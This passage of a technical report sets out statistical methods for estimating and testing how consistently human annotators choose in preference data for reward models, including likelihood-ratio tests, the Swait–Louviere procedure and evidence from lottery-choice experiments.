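Even without knowing the reward, the engineers can compare β across two contexts if the same pair appears in both. Suppose the annotator judges a pair many times when rested and many times when tired, and the log-odds of her choices are 2 when rested and 1 when tired. The reward gap between the two options cancels out of the ratio, so her β has fallen by half.

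Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove a general version for several annotators who share one reward function but each have their own coefficient. The data determine all the coefficients up to one common factor if two conditions hold. The comparisons must link all the items into one network. The annotators must also be linked into one network, where two annotators are linked if they both judged a pair whose items differ in reward. *Relatively Rational* likewise recovers ratios of rationality between people with shared utilities. The algebra is the same if the coefficients belong to contexts instead of people.

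Hard and easy pairs can't meet the second condition because no pair is both hard and easy, so the reward function has to connect the two contexts. A reward function with a fixed list of features can do this if the questions in each context vary all the features independently. The choices in each context then determine the product of that context's β and the feature weights θ. Requiring θ to be the same in every context and to have length 1 gives each β. If, within each pair in a context, the two summaries have the same tone, that context gives no information about the weight on tone, which has to be estimated from other data.

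A flexible reward model, such as a large neural network, connects separate sets of pairs more weakly. Suppose the annotator's log-odds on hard pairs are half what the engineers expected. Halving β would account for this, but so would halving the reward gaps in those pairs and leaving β unchanged, which a flexible enough network can do. Hosseini and colleagues point out that sharing a network couples the sets during training but doesn't make the coefficients identifiable.

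The coefficients' common factor may also be negative, because reversing every reward and every coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged. In the paper's simulations, training from a reward of zero found the right direction in all 200 runs when three annotators were reliable and one favoured the worse option, but never when one was reliable and three favoured the worse option. For a single annotator, a few pairs with an obvious winner are enough to determine the sign.

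Another way to fix the scale is to ask about single summaries. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds judgments of whether a response clears each of two thresholds, and proves that under Gaussian noise these determine both the reward and the noise. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a summary clears the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, its average perceived reward is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If it cleared the lower one only 69% of the time, the average would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. The comparison between contexts holds as long as the annotator's thresholds for "good enough" are the same in each.

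### Estimating the reward and β together

With a common scale, the engineers can estimate θ and β jointly. The simplest Bayesian method is a grid. They list candidate values of θ, all of length 1, and candidate values of β, and give every pair a starting probability. After each answer, they multiply each pair's probability by the probability of that answer under that pair, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

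Take two candidates for θ: accuracy alone, and accuracy and tone with equal weights of 0.71. Let β be either 1 or 2, and start with 25% on each combination. The annotator judges 10 pairs in which one summary is ahead by 1 on both features, and picks it 9 times. In 10 other pairs, one summary is ahead by 1 on accuracy and behind by 1 on tone, and she picks the more accurate one 6 times. The grid now looks like this:

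| Reward | β = 1 | β = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 16.9% | 4.7% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy and tone | 35.5% | 42.9% | 78.4% |
| Total | 52.4% | 47.6% | 100% |

If she cares about accuracy alone, her four failures to pick the more accurate summary in the second set are mistakes, and the lower β is much more likely. If she also cares about tone, the pairs in the second set are ties that give no information about β, and the higher β is slightly more likely. The bottom row averages over both possibilities. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this kind of averaging as the practical alternative to calibration. Picking the best θ first and then fitting β would hide the uncertainty. It would also tend to make β too high in small data sets, since a reward function fitted to a few answers partly fits the annotator's mistakes.

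Bobu and colleagues used a grid for a robot arm that moved cups from a shelf to a table. They started from a uniform distribution, and because nobody can list every path the arm might take, they approximated the option set with 1,500 sampled paths. A perfect simulated demonstration put the most probability on the right weights and the highest β in the grid. A real person's noisy demonstration led to the same weights with a lower β. (They treat a low β under every candidate reward as a warning that the robot has the wrong set of candidates.)

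A grid can't return a β above its highest value. If the estimates for two contexts both equal that value, the contexts may look the same even though neither β has been properly estimated. Each extra feature also multiplies the number of candidates in the grid, so programs for larger problems draw random samples from the joint distribution instead.

### One coefficient per person and context

With many annotators and several contexts, some combinations will contain only a few answers. A hierarchical model estimates them all together. It gives each person p one reward function that holds in every context, and a coefficient in each context c of the form

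log β(p, c) = m(c) + u(p) + v(p, c).

Here m(c) is the average for the context, u(p) is how far the person is above or below average across all contexts, and v(p, c) is what remains. In the model, u and v are draws from normal distributions centred on zero, with spreads estimated from the data. The typical ratio of β in context 2 to β in context 1 is exp(m(2) − m(1)). Using logarithms makes halving and doubling β changes of equal size. It also keeps β positive, so the model is unsuitable for people who reliably choose the worse option.

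The hierarchy pulls each coefficient towards a prior fitted to the others, most strongly where a person's answers give little information. This can create drift. Suppose the prior on log β is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and an annotator gets 25 of 40 pairs right at a gap of 0.25 and 88 of 100 at a gap of 1. Maximum likelihood alone gives β estimates of 2.04 and 1.99. With the prior, the most probable values are 1.17 and 1.87, which makes her look much less reliable on the small-gap pairs.

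Refitting with a wider prior exposes the problem. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimates become 1.56 and 1.96, so the hard-pair coefficient has changed by a third and the other hardly at all. Engineers should report the estimates under both priors and treat a coefficient that changes substantially with the prior as unmeasured.

### When the annotator makes no mistakes

As the previous section noted, the fitted β is infinite when an annotator's record is perfect. Perfect records are common in easy contexts. An annotator with a true β of 1 has an 8% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right at a gap of 2, and a 70% chance at a gap of 4.

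Dropping such contexts because they have no estimate badly biases the remaining estimates. At a gap of 4, every remaining context of 20 pairs contains at least one mistake. Even 19 correct answers give a β of only 0.74, so all the remaining estimates fall below the true value of 1.

A perfect record sets a lower limit on β. With 20 questions at a gap of 2, any β below 0.91 would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The engineers can report that β is probably above 0.91 and ask harder questions to learn more.

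Hosseini and colleagues ran into the same problem in training, where a consistent annotator's coefficient could grow without bound and a few of that person's mispredicted answers could then dominate the reward. They pass each raw coefficient through the tanh function, which levels off at 1, and divide by the largest result. This works well for weighting annotators but less well for measuring drift, because tanh shrinks the difference between high coefficients (2 and 3 become 0.96 and 0.995) and the division makes everyone's coefficient depend on the most trusted annotator's.

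### When β trades off against the value function

Many models of choice also have a parameter for how people turn quantities into value. Suppose the annotator's reward for a summary with x correct facts is x to the power α. With α = 1, each fact adds the same reward, and with α = 0.5, each extra fact adds less than the one before.

Suppose an annotator compares a summary containing four facts with one containing a single fact. If α is 0.5, the gap is 2 − 1 = 1, and a β of 1 gives log-odds of 1. If α is 1, the gap is 3, and a β of one third gives the same log-odds. We therefore can't use this pair to distinguish a reliable annotator with diminishing returns from a much noisier one without them. We can distinguish them by comparing nine facts with four, because the first annotator then has log-odds of 1 and picks the longer summary 73% of the time, while the second has log-odds of 1.67 and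 picks it 84% of the time.

When the questions cover too narrow a range, the estimates of α and β are strongly correlated, and an error in one hides an error in the other. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2021), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, found such correlations in well-known models of risky choice, categorization and memory. In their simulations, the correlations made it harder to detect differences between groups, which is the same task as detecting differences between contexts. They reduced the problem by changing how the models describe noise, for instance by assuming that people err at a constant rate whatever the gap. The change led to different conclusions about the parameters in two real data sets of risky choices.

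Engineers who want to measure β can't assume a constant error rate, because that removes β from the model. They can instead ask questions that cover a wide range of quantities and estimate one α for all contexts. If α can differ between contexts, curvature in the value function can be mistaken for a change in β, or can hide one.

### Checking that the procedure can recover β

All these problems depend on which questions are asked, so the engineers should test their procedure on simulated annotators before relying on it with real ones. In a parameter-recovery simulation, they choose true values of θ and β, simulate answers to the exact questions in the study, fit those answers with the same program, and compare the estimates with the true values. They repeat this many times for each value.

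*Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* gives a worked example of a parameter recovery test. The researchers simulated 143 virtual participants, each with the parameters fitted to one real participant, and refitted the models separately for each learning context. They reported the correlation and the root mean squared error between the true and recovered values.

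Both figures are needed, because a program that doubled every coefficient would still have a correlation of 1. Correlation is still the more common standard, and *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* calls anything above 0.75 excellent and anything below 0.4 poor. Most parameters in that study did well, but reward sensitivity, which usually multiplies the reward much as β does, reached only 0.459 in one model. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes a similar problem in a leading theory of risky choice, where the loss aversion parameter was hard to recover because another parameter also governed how people treat losses.

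One average over all the simulations can hide a failure in part of the range. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma show in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* that some values are easier to recover than others, and that how well one parameter is recovered depends on the other parameters. The standard-error formula shows why some values of β are harder to recover. A hundred pairs with a gap of 1 give a standard error of 0.23 if β is 1, but 0.75 if β is 4. The engineers should therefore check recovery separately in every context, over the whole range of β they think plausible.

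The most useful simulation for detecting drift uses an annotator with the same β in every context, so any difference between the fitted coefficients is an error of the procedure. For example, with a β of 1 and 100 pairs at a gap of 0.25, the fitted coefficient is above 2 in about one run in ten and negative in nearly as many. If engineers find such errors before the study begins, they can still change the questions.

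## Testing a shift against sampling error and against a change in noise

The annotator in the earlier example answers at random 10% of the time. The engineers, who don't know this, fit a β of about 1.8 to close pairs and about 1 to easy ones. They first need to rule out sampling error. If it doesn't explain the difference, they have to decide whether she chose less reliably on the easy pairs or their model is wrong. With some sets of questions, they can't tell which is true no matter how many answers she gives.

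### One β or several

The likelihood-ratio test compares two fits to the same answers, one with a single β for all contexts and one with a separate β for each. The second fit is never worse, because equal coefficients are among the values it allows. The test statistic measures how much better it is:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate βs − log-likelihood with one β).

If the model is right and β is the same everywhere, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra coefficient in the second fit. With two contexts there is one degree of freedom, and LR exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. With three contexts there are two, and the 5% threshold is 5.99.

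Suppose the annotator gets 142 of 200 pairs right at a gap of 0.5 and 190 of 200 at a gap of 3, which is about what her lapses imply. The best single β is 1.09, with a log-likelihood of −163.2. Fitting each gap separately gives coefficients of 1.79 and 0.98 and raises the log-likelihood to −160.1. LR is therefore 6.2, and a value that large would occur only about 1.3% of the time if β were constant. If she had judged 50 pairs at each gap with the same proportions correct, LR would be a quarter as large, about 1.5, and the engineers couldn't reject a constant β.

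Real samples scatter around these values. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981) gives a shortcut for estimating a test's power, the chance that it rejects a false null hypothesis. The statistic computed from the expected counts serves as the noncentrality of a chi-squared distribution, which measures how far the distribution has moved from its form under the null hypothesis. In the paper's example, the shortcut came very close to the exact power of the likelihood-ratio test. For this annotator, it gives a 70% chance of rejecting a constant β with 200 pairs per gap and a 24% chance with 50. An 80% chance takes about 250 pairs per gap. A pass with 50 pairs per gap is therefore weak evidence that β is constant, since she would usually pass despite her lapses.

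The engineers could instead use a Wald test, which divides the difference between the two coefficients by its standard error. The likelihood ratio is usually safer. In a three-option example with 1,000 choices, Hausman and McFadden found that a nominal 5% Wald test rejected a true model 5.8% of the time, against 5.0% for the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio can also be used when an annotator makes no mistakes. With 50 pairs at a gap of 3, this annotator has a 7% chance of a perfect record, which would make her fitted β infinite and the Wald test unusable. The log-likelihood of a perfect record rises only to zero, so LR is still finite. The chi-squared threshold is unreliable with so few mistakes, but the engineers should get a better one by simulating answers from the single-β fit.

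### Repeated answers and many contexts

The test treats all answers as independent, but answers from the same person aren't independent when people differ in reliability. Suppose ten annotators judge 20 pairs each in one context, ten others judge 20 each in a second context, and every gap is 1. Half the population they come from has a β of 0.53, and half has a β of 1.59. Context doesn't change anyone's β, but one group may happen to contain more of the reliable people. The variance of each group's accuracy is almost twice what the test assumes, so a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm about 16% of the time. Collecting more answers from the same people raises the false-alarm rate, to about 42% with 100 answers each.

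It helps to have the same people judge both contexts, because a reliable person then raises both coefficients. The likelihood should also keep each person's answers together. *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (Hess and Rose, 2012) gives the standard form, in which one person's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all their answers at a given value of the coefficients, averaged over the distribution of coefficients in the population. The hierarchical model in the previous section works this way, and the engineers can fit it once with the same average m(c) in every context and once with a free average for each. As a rougher check, they can resample whole annotators with replacement and refit many times to see how much the difference between contexts varies.

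Testing many contexts also creates false alarms. Ten contexts make 45 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce more than two false alarms on average if nothing had changed. A single test of whether all ten coefficients are equal has 9 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 16.9. It keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% but makes a shift in one context harder to find. A noncentrality of 6.2 gives a 70% chance of rejection with 1 degree of freedom, but only about 35% with 9.

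If one comparison matters more than the rest, the engineers should name it before they see the data. If they want to test all 45, they can test each at 5% divided by 45, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% even when the tests overlap. They shouldn't combine the error rates as if the tests were independent. Hausman and McFadden warn against this for tests on a single sample, and two of their own tests were perfectly negatively correlated.

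### The Swait–Louviere procedure

A significant LR rejects a constant β, but the cause could be a noisier annotator or a wrong reward function. In 1993 the choice modellers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a procedure for separating a difference in noise from a difference in what people want. It relies on a change in β multiplying every feature weight in the reward by the same number.

Suppose the reward has K features and there are two contexts. A fit to one context has K free numbers, since it can't separate β from the weights. The engineers fit three models:

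| Model | Reward weights | β | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Different in each context | Part of the weights | 2K |
| Shared reward, free scale | Same in both | May differ | K + 1 |
| Shared reward, equal scale | Same in both | Same in both | K |

The first test compares the top two rows and has 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom. If it rejects the shared reward, the weights in one context are not a multiple of the weights in the other, so a change in noise alone cannot explain the difference. Either the model has a structural error or the annotator wants different things in the two contexts. The engineers should stop there, because the ratio of the two coefficients has no clear meaning when the weights are not proportional.

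If the first test does not reject the shared reward, the second test compares the bottom two rows. It has (K + 1) − K = 1 degree of freedom, and a rejection means that β differs between the contexts. With M contexts, the first test has (M − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom and the second has M − 1.

In the confident-tone example, the first test can expose a wrong reward. The engineers' accuracy-only fits gave a β of 1.5 in one group of pairs and 0.5 in the other. Suppose they also record the length of each summary, which varies independently within both groups and adds 0.4 to the annotator's log-odds per unit. Their separate fits now give accuracy weights of 1.5 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, but a length weight of 0.4 in both. A noise change that cut the accuracy weight to a third would also have cut the length weight to a third. With enough answers, the test will therefore reject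 the shared reward, even though the engineers never measured tone.

The procedure would not detect every missing feature. If the model omits tone, and tone merely varies more in one context, the weights on accuracy and length shrink there by about the same factor, and the procedure would classify this as a change in noise.

Davis and colleagues publish all the numbers needed to follow the procedure on real data. They asked 52 members of fishing organizations in Chile why people don't monitor the marine areas their organizations manage. Each question showed four of seven possible reasons, and the fishers picked the most and least important. The two contexts are the "most" choices and the "least" choices. The sign of the reward is reversed for the "least" choices. One of the seven reasons serves as the baseline, so there are six weights.

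The separate fits have a combined log-likelihood of −852.05. Sharing the weights but leaving the scale free lowers it to −855.25, which gives a statistic of 6.4 on 5 degrees of freedom, well below the threshold of 11.07. Forcing the scale to be equal as well lowers it to −863.46, for a statistic of 16.4 on 1 degree of freedom. By the rules of the procedure, the fishers had one set of priorities and were much less consistent about the least important reason, with a β only 0.37 times as large. (The calculation treats the choices as independent although each fisher made several.)

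The separate weights are less reassuring, because the reason with the largest positive weight in the "most" choices, 0.69, had a weight of −0.16 in the "least" choices. When Davis and colleagues allowed for two groups of fishers that differed in consistency, they concluded that the "least" choices of about three quarters of the sample held no useful information. Nearly random choices are compatible with many different priorities, so the first test had little chance of finding a disagreement.

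When β is zero, the choices are compatible with any reward. In a survey about environmental offsets, Davis and colleagues tested whether the 68 of 318 respondents whose answers looked random shared a reward with the rest. The test did not reject a shared reward, with a statistic of 8.34 against a threshold of 9.49. But the fitted scale for the random-looking group was 0.00000002, so the result is consistent with "the same preferences with more noise" even though this group's answers revealed no preferences.

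A simulation showed a less obvious failure. One group of 5,000 people cared about four features, and the other group of 5,000 cared about only two of them and had much larger errors. The first test gave a statistic of 0.02 on 3 degrees of freedom, which indicates almost no disagreement. The shared fit gave the second group weights of 0.04 and −0.04 on the features it ignored, too close to zero for the test to detect the difference. Engineers who accepted that result would build a reward function that attributes to these people tastes they don't have. Before accepting a shared reward, they should look at the separate weights with their standard errors and work out how large a disagreement the test could have detected with their data.

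### Several gaps in every context

When β is the only unknown, K is 1 and the first test has K − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom. The separate model and the model with a shared reward and free scale are then identical, so the test can't compare them. The engineers can still test whether β differs between contexts, but they can't use this procedure to determine whether a change in noise adequately explains the difference.

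When each context has a single gap, fitting a separate β to each context can match any accuracy exactly. A coefficient of 1.77 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.97 at a gap of 3 reproduces the random answerer's behaviour. A different annotator who never lapses but has those two coefficients would give the same answers with the same probabilities. More pairs at the same two gaps would make both estimates more precise but would not distinguish the two annotators.

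So every context needs either several gaps or several features that vary separately. With several gaps, the engineers can test within each context by comparing the straight line βΔ with a fit that allows any accuracy at each gap. A context with G different gaps gives G − 1 degrees of freedom. If the engineers give the random answerer 200 pairs with a gap of 0.5 and 200 with a gap of 3, mixed in a single session, the expected counts again give an LR of 6.2. But tiredness can't explain the result this time, because she was equally tired for both kinds of pair. Her log-odds are not proportional to the gap, so no single β can fit the session.

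Using the same gaps in both contexts also shows what kind of change has taken place. Suppose a rested annotator has a β of 1. When she is tired, either her β falls to 0.6 or she keeps a β of 1 but answers 20% of the pairs at random. If the engineers fit β separately at each gap, they would expect:

| | Fitted β at gap 0.5 | Fitted β at gap 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tired, lower β | 0.60 | 0.60 |
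| Tired, 20% random answers | 0.79 | 0.61 |

At a gap of 3 alone, the two tired annotators look almost identical. The smaller gap can distinguish them in principle, but detecting the difference between 0.79 and 0.61 with 80% probability would take about 4,000 pairs at each gap. Raising the larger gap from 3 to 6 reduces this to about 700, because lapses limit accuracy most on the easiest pairs. The engineers should therefore include some pairs much easier than those that give the most precise β.

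Features help only if they vary separately within each context. In the original confident-tone example, recording the tone would not have helped the engineers analyse either group on its own, because within each group accuracy always came with the same tone.

The engineers should also use the same range of gaps and features in both contexts. Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling the choices of individual decision-makers*, warn that the set of questions a person receives can create apparent differences in taste or consistency. For instance, a set with unusually high prices can make people look more or less sensitive to price.

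### Removing an option

If each question has three or more options, the engineers can test the choice rule without comparing contexts. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds between two options don't depend on the other options. The engineers can therefore fit β to all the choices, remove one option and the answers where people picked it, and fit β again to the rest. The two estimates should agree if the rule holds. Hausman and McFadden published a formal version of this test in *Econometrica* in 1984.

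With one coefficient, the statistic is

T = (β from reduced set − β from full set)² / (variance from reduced set − variance from full set).

The test subtracts the variances because, if the model is true, no estimate from these data can be more precise than the full one in large samples. The variance of the difference between the two estimates then equals the variance of the reduced estimate minus that of the full one, even though both estimates are uncertain and share most of their data. T follows a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom, or with as many as there are coefficients to compare.

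Suppose the annotator picks the best of three summaries 1,000 times. The engineers believe the first is worth 1 and the others 0. She picks the first 500 times, the second 300 times and the third 200 times. The full set gives a β of log(2 × 500/500), or 0.69. Without the third summary, β is log(500/300), or 0.51. The variances are 0.0040 and 0.0053, so T is about 25, far above 3.84.

There are at least two explanations. She may follow the Boltzmann rule and like the second summary better than the third, in which case the reward function is wrong. Or the third summary may closely resemble the first and lose choices mainly to it, which the Boltzmann rule does not allow. Hausman and McFadden say that a rejection may come from a failure of the independence property, the wrong variables, or both.

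Their main example used data on 1,408 households that owned an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or neither. When they removed the households without a dryer, the coefficient on operating cost almost tripled, from −0.013 to −0.036, while the coefficient on purchase cost stayed at −0.016. A difference in noise would have multiplied both coefficients by the same factor. The test statistic was 20.9 on 6 degrees of freedom, which rejects the model at the 1% level. Removing the households with electric dryers instead gave the operating cost coefficient the wrong sign and a test statistic of 94.1.

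When the engineers run the test within one context, both fits use answers from the same people under the same conditions, so a change in noise between contexts can't make the test fail. Differences between people still can, because if careful and careless annotators each follow the Boltzmann rule with their own β, their pooled choices generally don't follow it. The engineers can respond by using a model in which coefficients vary from person to person. *Specification test on mixed logit models* (Hahn, Hausman and Lustig, 2020) extends the test to such models.

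RLHF usually relies on pairs, and removing one option from a pair leaves no choice. But the model still requires log-odds to add up across pairs that share items. If summary A beats B with log-odds of 1 and B beats C with log-odds of 1, A should beat C with log-odds of 2. Engineers can check this without knowing any of the rewards. The random answerer fails the check. When the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1, her log-odds are 1.68 for each pair, which add up to 3.36, but her log-odds for A over C are only 2.65. An 80% chance of detecting this would require about 500 answers to each of the three comparisons, from her or from annotators just like her.

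Researchers disagree about how well the option-removal tests work in practice. Hausman and McFadden found nearly perfect false-alarm rates in their three-option example. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reviews later simulations with much less favourable results. In one set, the tests often rejected data that satisfied the independence property, even in extremely large samples, and often passed data that didn't. The computed T can also be negative, because the estimated variances are not always in the right order.

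Seshadri and Ugander give a theoretical limit on every possible test. A test that guards against any violation needs a number of answers that grows at least with the square root of the combined size of all the option sets. With 20 items, that combined size is 380 for all the pairs but more than 10 million for all possible sets. Nobody can run a fully general test on a robot demonstration, where the options are thousands of paths. Engineers have to choose a specific violation to look for, such as a suspected effect of similar options, and simulate the test on their own design before they trust its threshold.

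### The dispute over separating noise from taste

The Swait–Louviere procedure compares contexts that the engineers define in advance. Choice modellers disagree about more ambitious attempts to estimate how noisy each person's choices are without predefined contexts.

In the usual model of differences between people, called mixed logit, everyone has their own weight on each feature, typically drawn from a normal distribution. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, added a second source of variation. Each person also has a positive scale factor that multiplies the average weights, so all of that person's weights can be large or small together. In this report's notation, the weights that determine a person's log-odds are

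(person's β) × θ + (person's own deviations),

where θ is the average taste. They tested the idea on ten data sets, with choices ranging from medical tests to pizza delivery. In the version published in 2010, as in the working paper, models with a scale factor beat mixed logit on all ten by two criteria that reward fit and penalize extra parameters. The new model was better at describing people who almost always decide on one feature and people whose choices look nearly random.

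Hess and Rose argue that the scale factor should not be read as a measure of each person's reliability, because scale and weights trade off against each other. A person with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 may be half as reliable as someone with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, or may care half as much about both features. A mixed logit model that allows the weights to be correlated already includes people of both kinds. In their view, adding a scale factor improves the fit by making the distribution of weights more flexible.

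Hess and Rose show that apparent evidence of differences in noise can depend on the distribution chosen for the weights. They used 17,020 choices between routes by 2,197 people in Denmark, where each route had a travel time and a cost. With correlated normal weights, adding a lognormal scale factor raised the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter, which would usually count as overwhelming evidence that people differ in noise. With lognormal weights, adding the scale factor raised the log-likelihood by less than 3. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the scale factor could no longer change the shape of the distribution. Hess and Rose attribute the remaining difference to simulation error because the two models are formally equivalent.

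Fiebig and colleagues concede that observed choices can't distinguish a population differing only in noise from one whose weights all rise and fall in proportion. Their results are good evidence that weights often do vary in that way. But Hess and Rose seem clearly right that better fit can't show that noise is the cause. If engineers fit a separate scale for every annotator and find wide variation, they can use it to predict choices, but they still can't tell careless annotators from indifferent ones.

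Hess and Rose exempt models that tie the scale to something observed, such as the conditions under which people chose, so their critique doesn't apply to the Swait–Louviere procedure. Engineers who compare rested and tired annotators can check whether the weights changed in proportion. But calling a proportional change "noise" assumes that tiredness doesn't make people care less about everything at once, and Hess and Rose caution that unmodelled differences in taste can end up in the scale even in these models. They suggest using other evidence about the scale, for instance by modelling it jointly with a measure of how engaged people were with the survey.

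Another option is to use the same calibration reward in both contexts, so that the reward gaps don't depend on the annotator's own tastes. If her log-odds then fell by the same proportion at several gaps, the fall would be hard to explain except as more noise, provided she kept applying the rule when she was tired.

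## Shifts with the difficulty of the task

People make more mistakes on hard questions, so engineers often group questions by difficulty, then compare the rationality coefficient β fitted to each group. Whether β should differ between the groups depends on what makes the questions hard.

### Three meanings of difficulty

A comparison can be hard because the two options are almost equally good. The Boltzmann model already predicts more mistakes on such pairs, so a smaller reward gap alone should not change the fitted β. If it does, that is a reason to suspect the reward function or the choice rule. The choice rule would be wrong, for example, if the annotator sometimes answered at random.

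A comparison can also be hard because working out what each option is worth takes effort. Two summaries of 600 words are harder to judge than two of 60 words with the same reward gap. Time pressure and mental load, such as remembering a number while judging, also make evaluation harder. Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that trade-offs matter most. In their theory, options are easier to compare when they are similar feature by feature or when one comes close to beating the other on every feature. If summary A is much more accurate than B but much less readable, the pair is harder than one in which A is slightly more accurate and equally readable, even if the reward gaps are equal. The annotator's noise may really rise on such pairs, which would lower β.

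Finally, some tasks need planning, because the value of a choice depends on what the person can do afterwards. The coefficient then multiplies long-run value, which is the reward of an action plus the reward expected afterwards. Suppose a shopper can enter aisle A, which gives 1 point at once and nothing later, or aisle B, which gives nothing at once and 3 points later, so B is better by 2 points. A shopper who considers only the immediate reward, with a β of 1, picks B 27% of the time. Engineers who assume she plans fully would fit a β of −0.5. If A instead gives 1 point at once and 1 later while B gives nothing, she picks A 73% of the time and they fit a β of 0.5. If neither aisle gives anything later, they fit a β of 1. The shopper's own β is 1 in all three cases, but she uses a different procedure from the one in the model, so this is structural misspecification.

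Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, fitted a rationality coefficient to spoken directions through a supermarket from 400 older adults, using the same reward and planning model for everyone. Their program recovered the coefficient well from simulated shoppers who followed the model. But a real participant who planned only a few steps ahead could also get a low coefficient, so a low value alone doesn't distinguish short-sighted planning from noisy choice.

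### Crossing reward gap with evaluation difficulty

In ordinary data, long summaries may also differ less in quality, which mixes the difficulty of length with the difficulty of a small quality gap. The engineers can separate the two by using the calibration reward from earlier to prepare both short and long pairs with gaps of 1, 2 and 4. Shuffling all six kinds of pair into one session keeps tiredness from affecting one kind more than another. If two programs, X and Y, write the summaries, each should produce the better one in half the pairs of every kind.

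Suppose the annotator has a β of 1 on short pairs at every gap. On the long pairs, the engineers would expect these coefficients:

| What happens on long pairs | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length makes no difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Her noise doubles | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She reads only the opening | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| She leans towards X, and X is better | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
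| She leans towards X, and Y is better | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Only the second row shows a change in noise alone, where β falls by the same proportion at every gap. The third row assumes that half the long pairs differ only in their openings and the other half only further down. She judges the first half as reliably as before and guesses on the rest. In the last two rows, her β falls to 0.5, and she also adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing program X's summary because she expects X to be better.

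With three gaps, the engineers would need about 480 long pairs per gap for an 80% chance of distinguishing the annotator who reads only the opening from one with a constant β. They would need far fewer if they guessed the shortcut and sorted the pairs by where the difference lies. β would then be 1 for pairs that differ in the opening and 0 for the others. At a gap of 2, about 22 pairs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference in β.

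The engineers would miss the lean towards X if they pooled the pairs that X won with those that Y won. They would fit 0.47, 0.47 and 0.48 at the three gaps and conclude that only her noise had changed. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews models that give reason to expect such leanings. In these models, the brain handles imprecise information in a roughly Bayesian way. The less clearly people can judge the options, the more they rely on what they expected, so imprecision produces systematic bias as well as scatter.

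### Lotteries with a known answer

The closest study to the crossed design is *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (2023), in which Enke and Shubatt asked 1,148 people which lottery in a set would pay the most on average over many runs. Most of the 2,220 problems had two lotteries. Participants could earn a $10 bonus for a correct answer, whatever the lotteries paid, so the researchers knew the right answer and the size of every gap, as with a calibration reward.

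The best predictor of mistakes was a measure called excess dissimilarity, which is the area between the two lotteries' cumulative payout curves minus the difference in their average payouts. For example, an 80% chance of $20 has an average payout of $16, a 70% chance of $21 has an average of $14.70, and the excess dissimilarity between them is 1.4. Replacing the second lottery with a 21% chance of $70 leaves both averages unchanged but raises the excess dissimilarity to 21. The comparison is harder because the first lottery is now much more likely to pay, while the second has a much larger prize. Across problems, the logarithm of excess dissimilarity had a correlation of about 0.5 with the error rate, and closeness of the averages was a much weaker predictor.

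Enke and Shubatt combined the measure with features such as the number of payouts into an index of complexity, and applied it to nearly a million ordinary lottery choices. In most of these data, which Peterson and colleagues had collected, participants faced the same problem five times in a row. The share who switched their choice at least once was 35 percentage points higher for the most complex problems than for the simplest. Controlling for the gap in average payout barely changed the relationship.

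The index also improved models of what people chose. With one β for all problems, a model in which people want the highest average payout explained 46% of the variation in choice rates. Letting β depend on complexity raised this to 60%. Prospect theory with a constant β explained 58%. It changes the reward function by distorting payouts and probabilities and giving losses extra weight. Combining the two changes explained 69%, so neither the noise nor the reward function accounts for everything on its own.

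Enke and Shubatt also tested whether complexity made choices noisier or biased people against complex options. They used the known-answer problems that offered a lottery or a fixed payment. A bias against complex lotteries should make people pick them less often whether or not the lottery is the right answer. Instead, complexity moved choices towards 50% in both cases. Its correlation with picking the lottery was −0.42 when the lottery was right and +0.46 when it was wrong.

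This is good evidence against a general aversion to complexity, and it makes a real rise in noise likely. It doesn't establish that β fell by the same proportion at every gap, because reading only part of the problem would also pull choices towards 50%. In another experiment, Enke and Shubatt changed participants' beliefs about which option was better, creating the same kind of lean as the annotator's towards program X. The beliefs had more influence on complex problems, although the result was significant at the 5% level with only one of their two indices.

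Some people may also change how they choose when a task gets harder. *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion* (Georgalos and Nabil, 2025) reanalysed a lottery experiment that measured complexity by the number of possible payouts. A "toolbox" model, in which people can switch to simple rules of thumb, fitted and predicted most participants' choices best. This supports structural misspecification in very complex problems, which the comparison between models was designed to detect.

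Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, also repeated lottery pairs, but found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained why people varied their choices. Conflicts between salient attributes, such as the probabilities of extreme payouts, explained it better. This result may conflict less with Enke and Shubatt's than it seems to, since lotteries with high excess dissimilarity also tend to have conflicting advantages. The disagreement is about whether people can't find the better option or deliberately alternate between two attractive ones. Enke and Shubatt don't rule out deliberate randomization, and a low β is consistent with either explanation.

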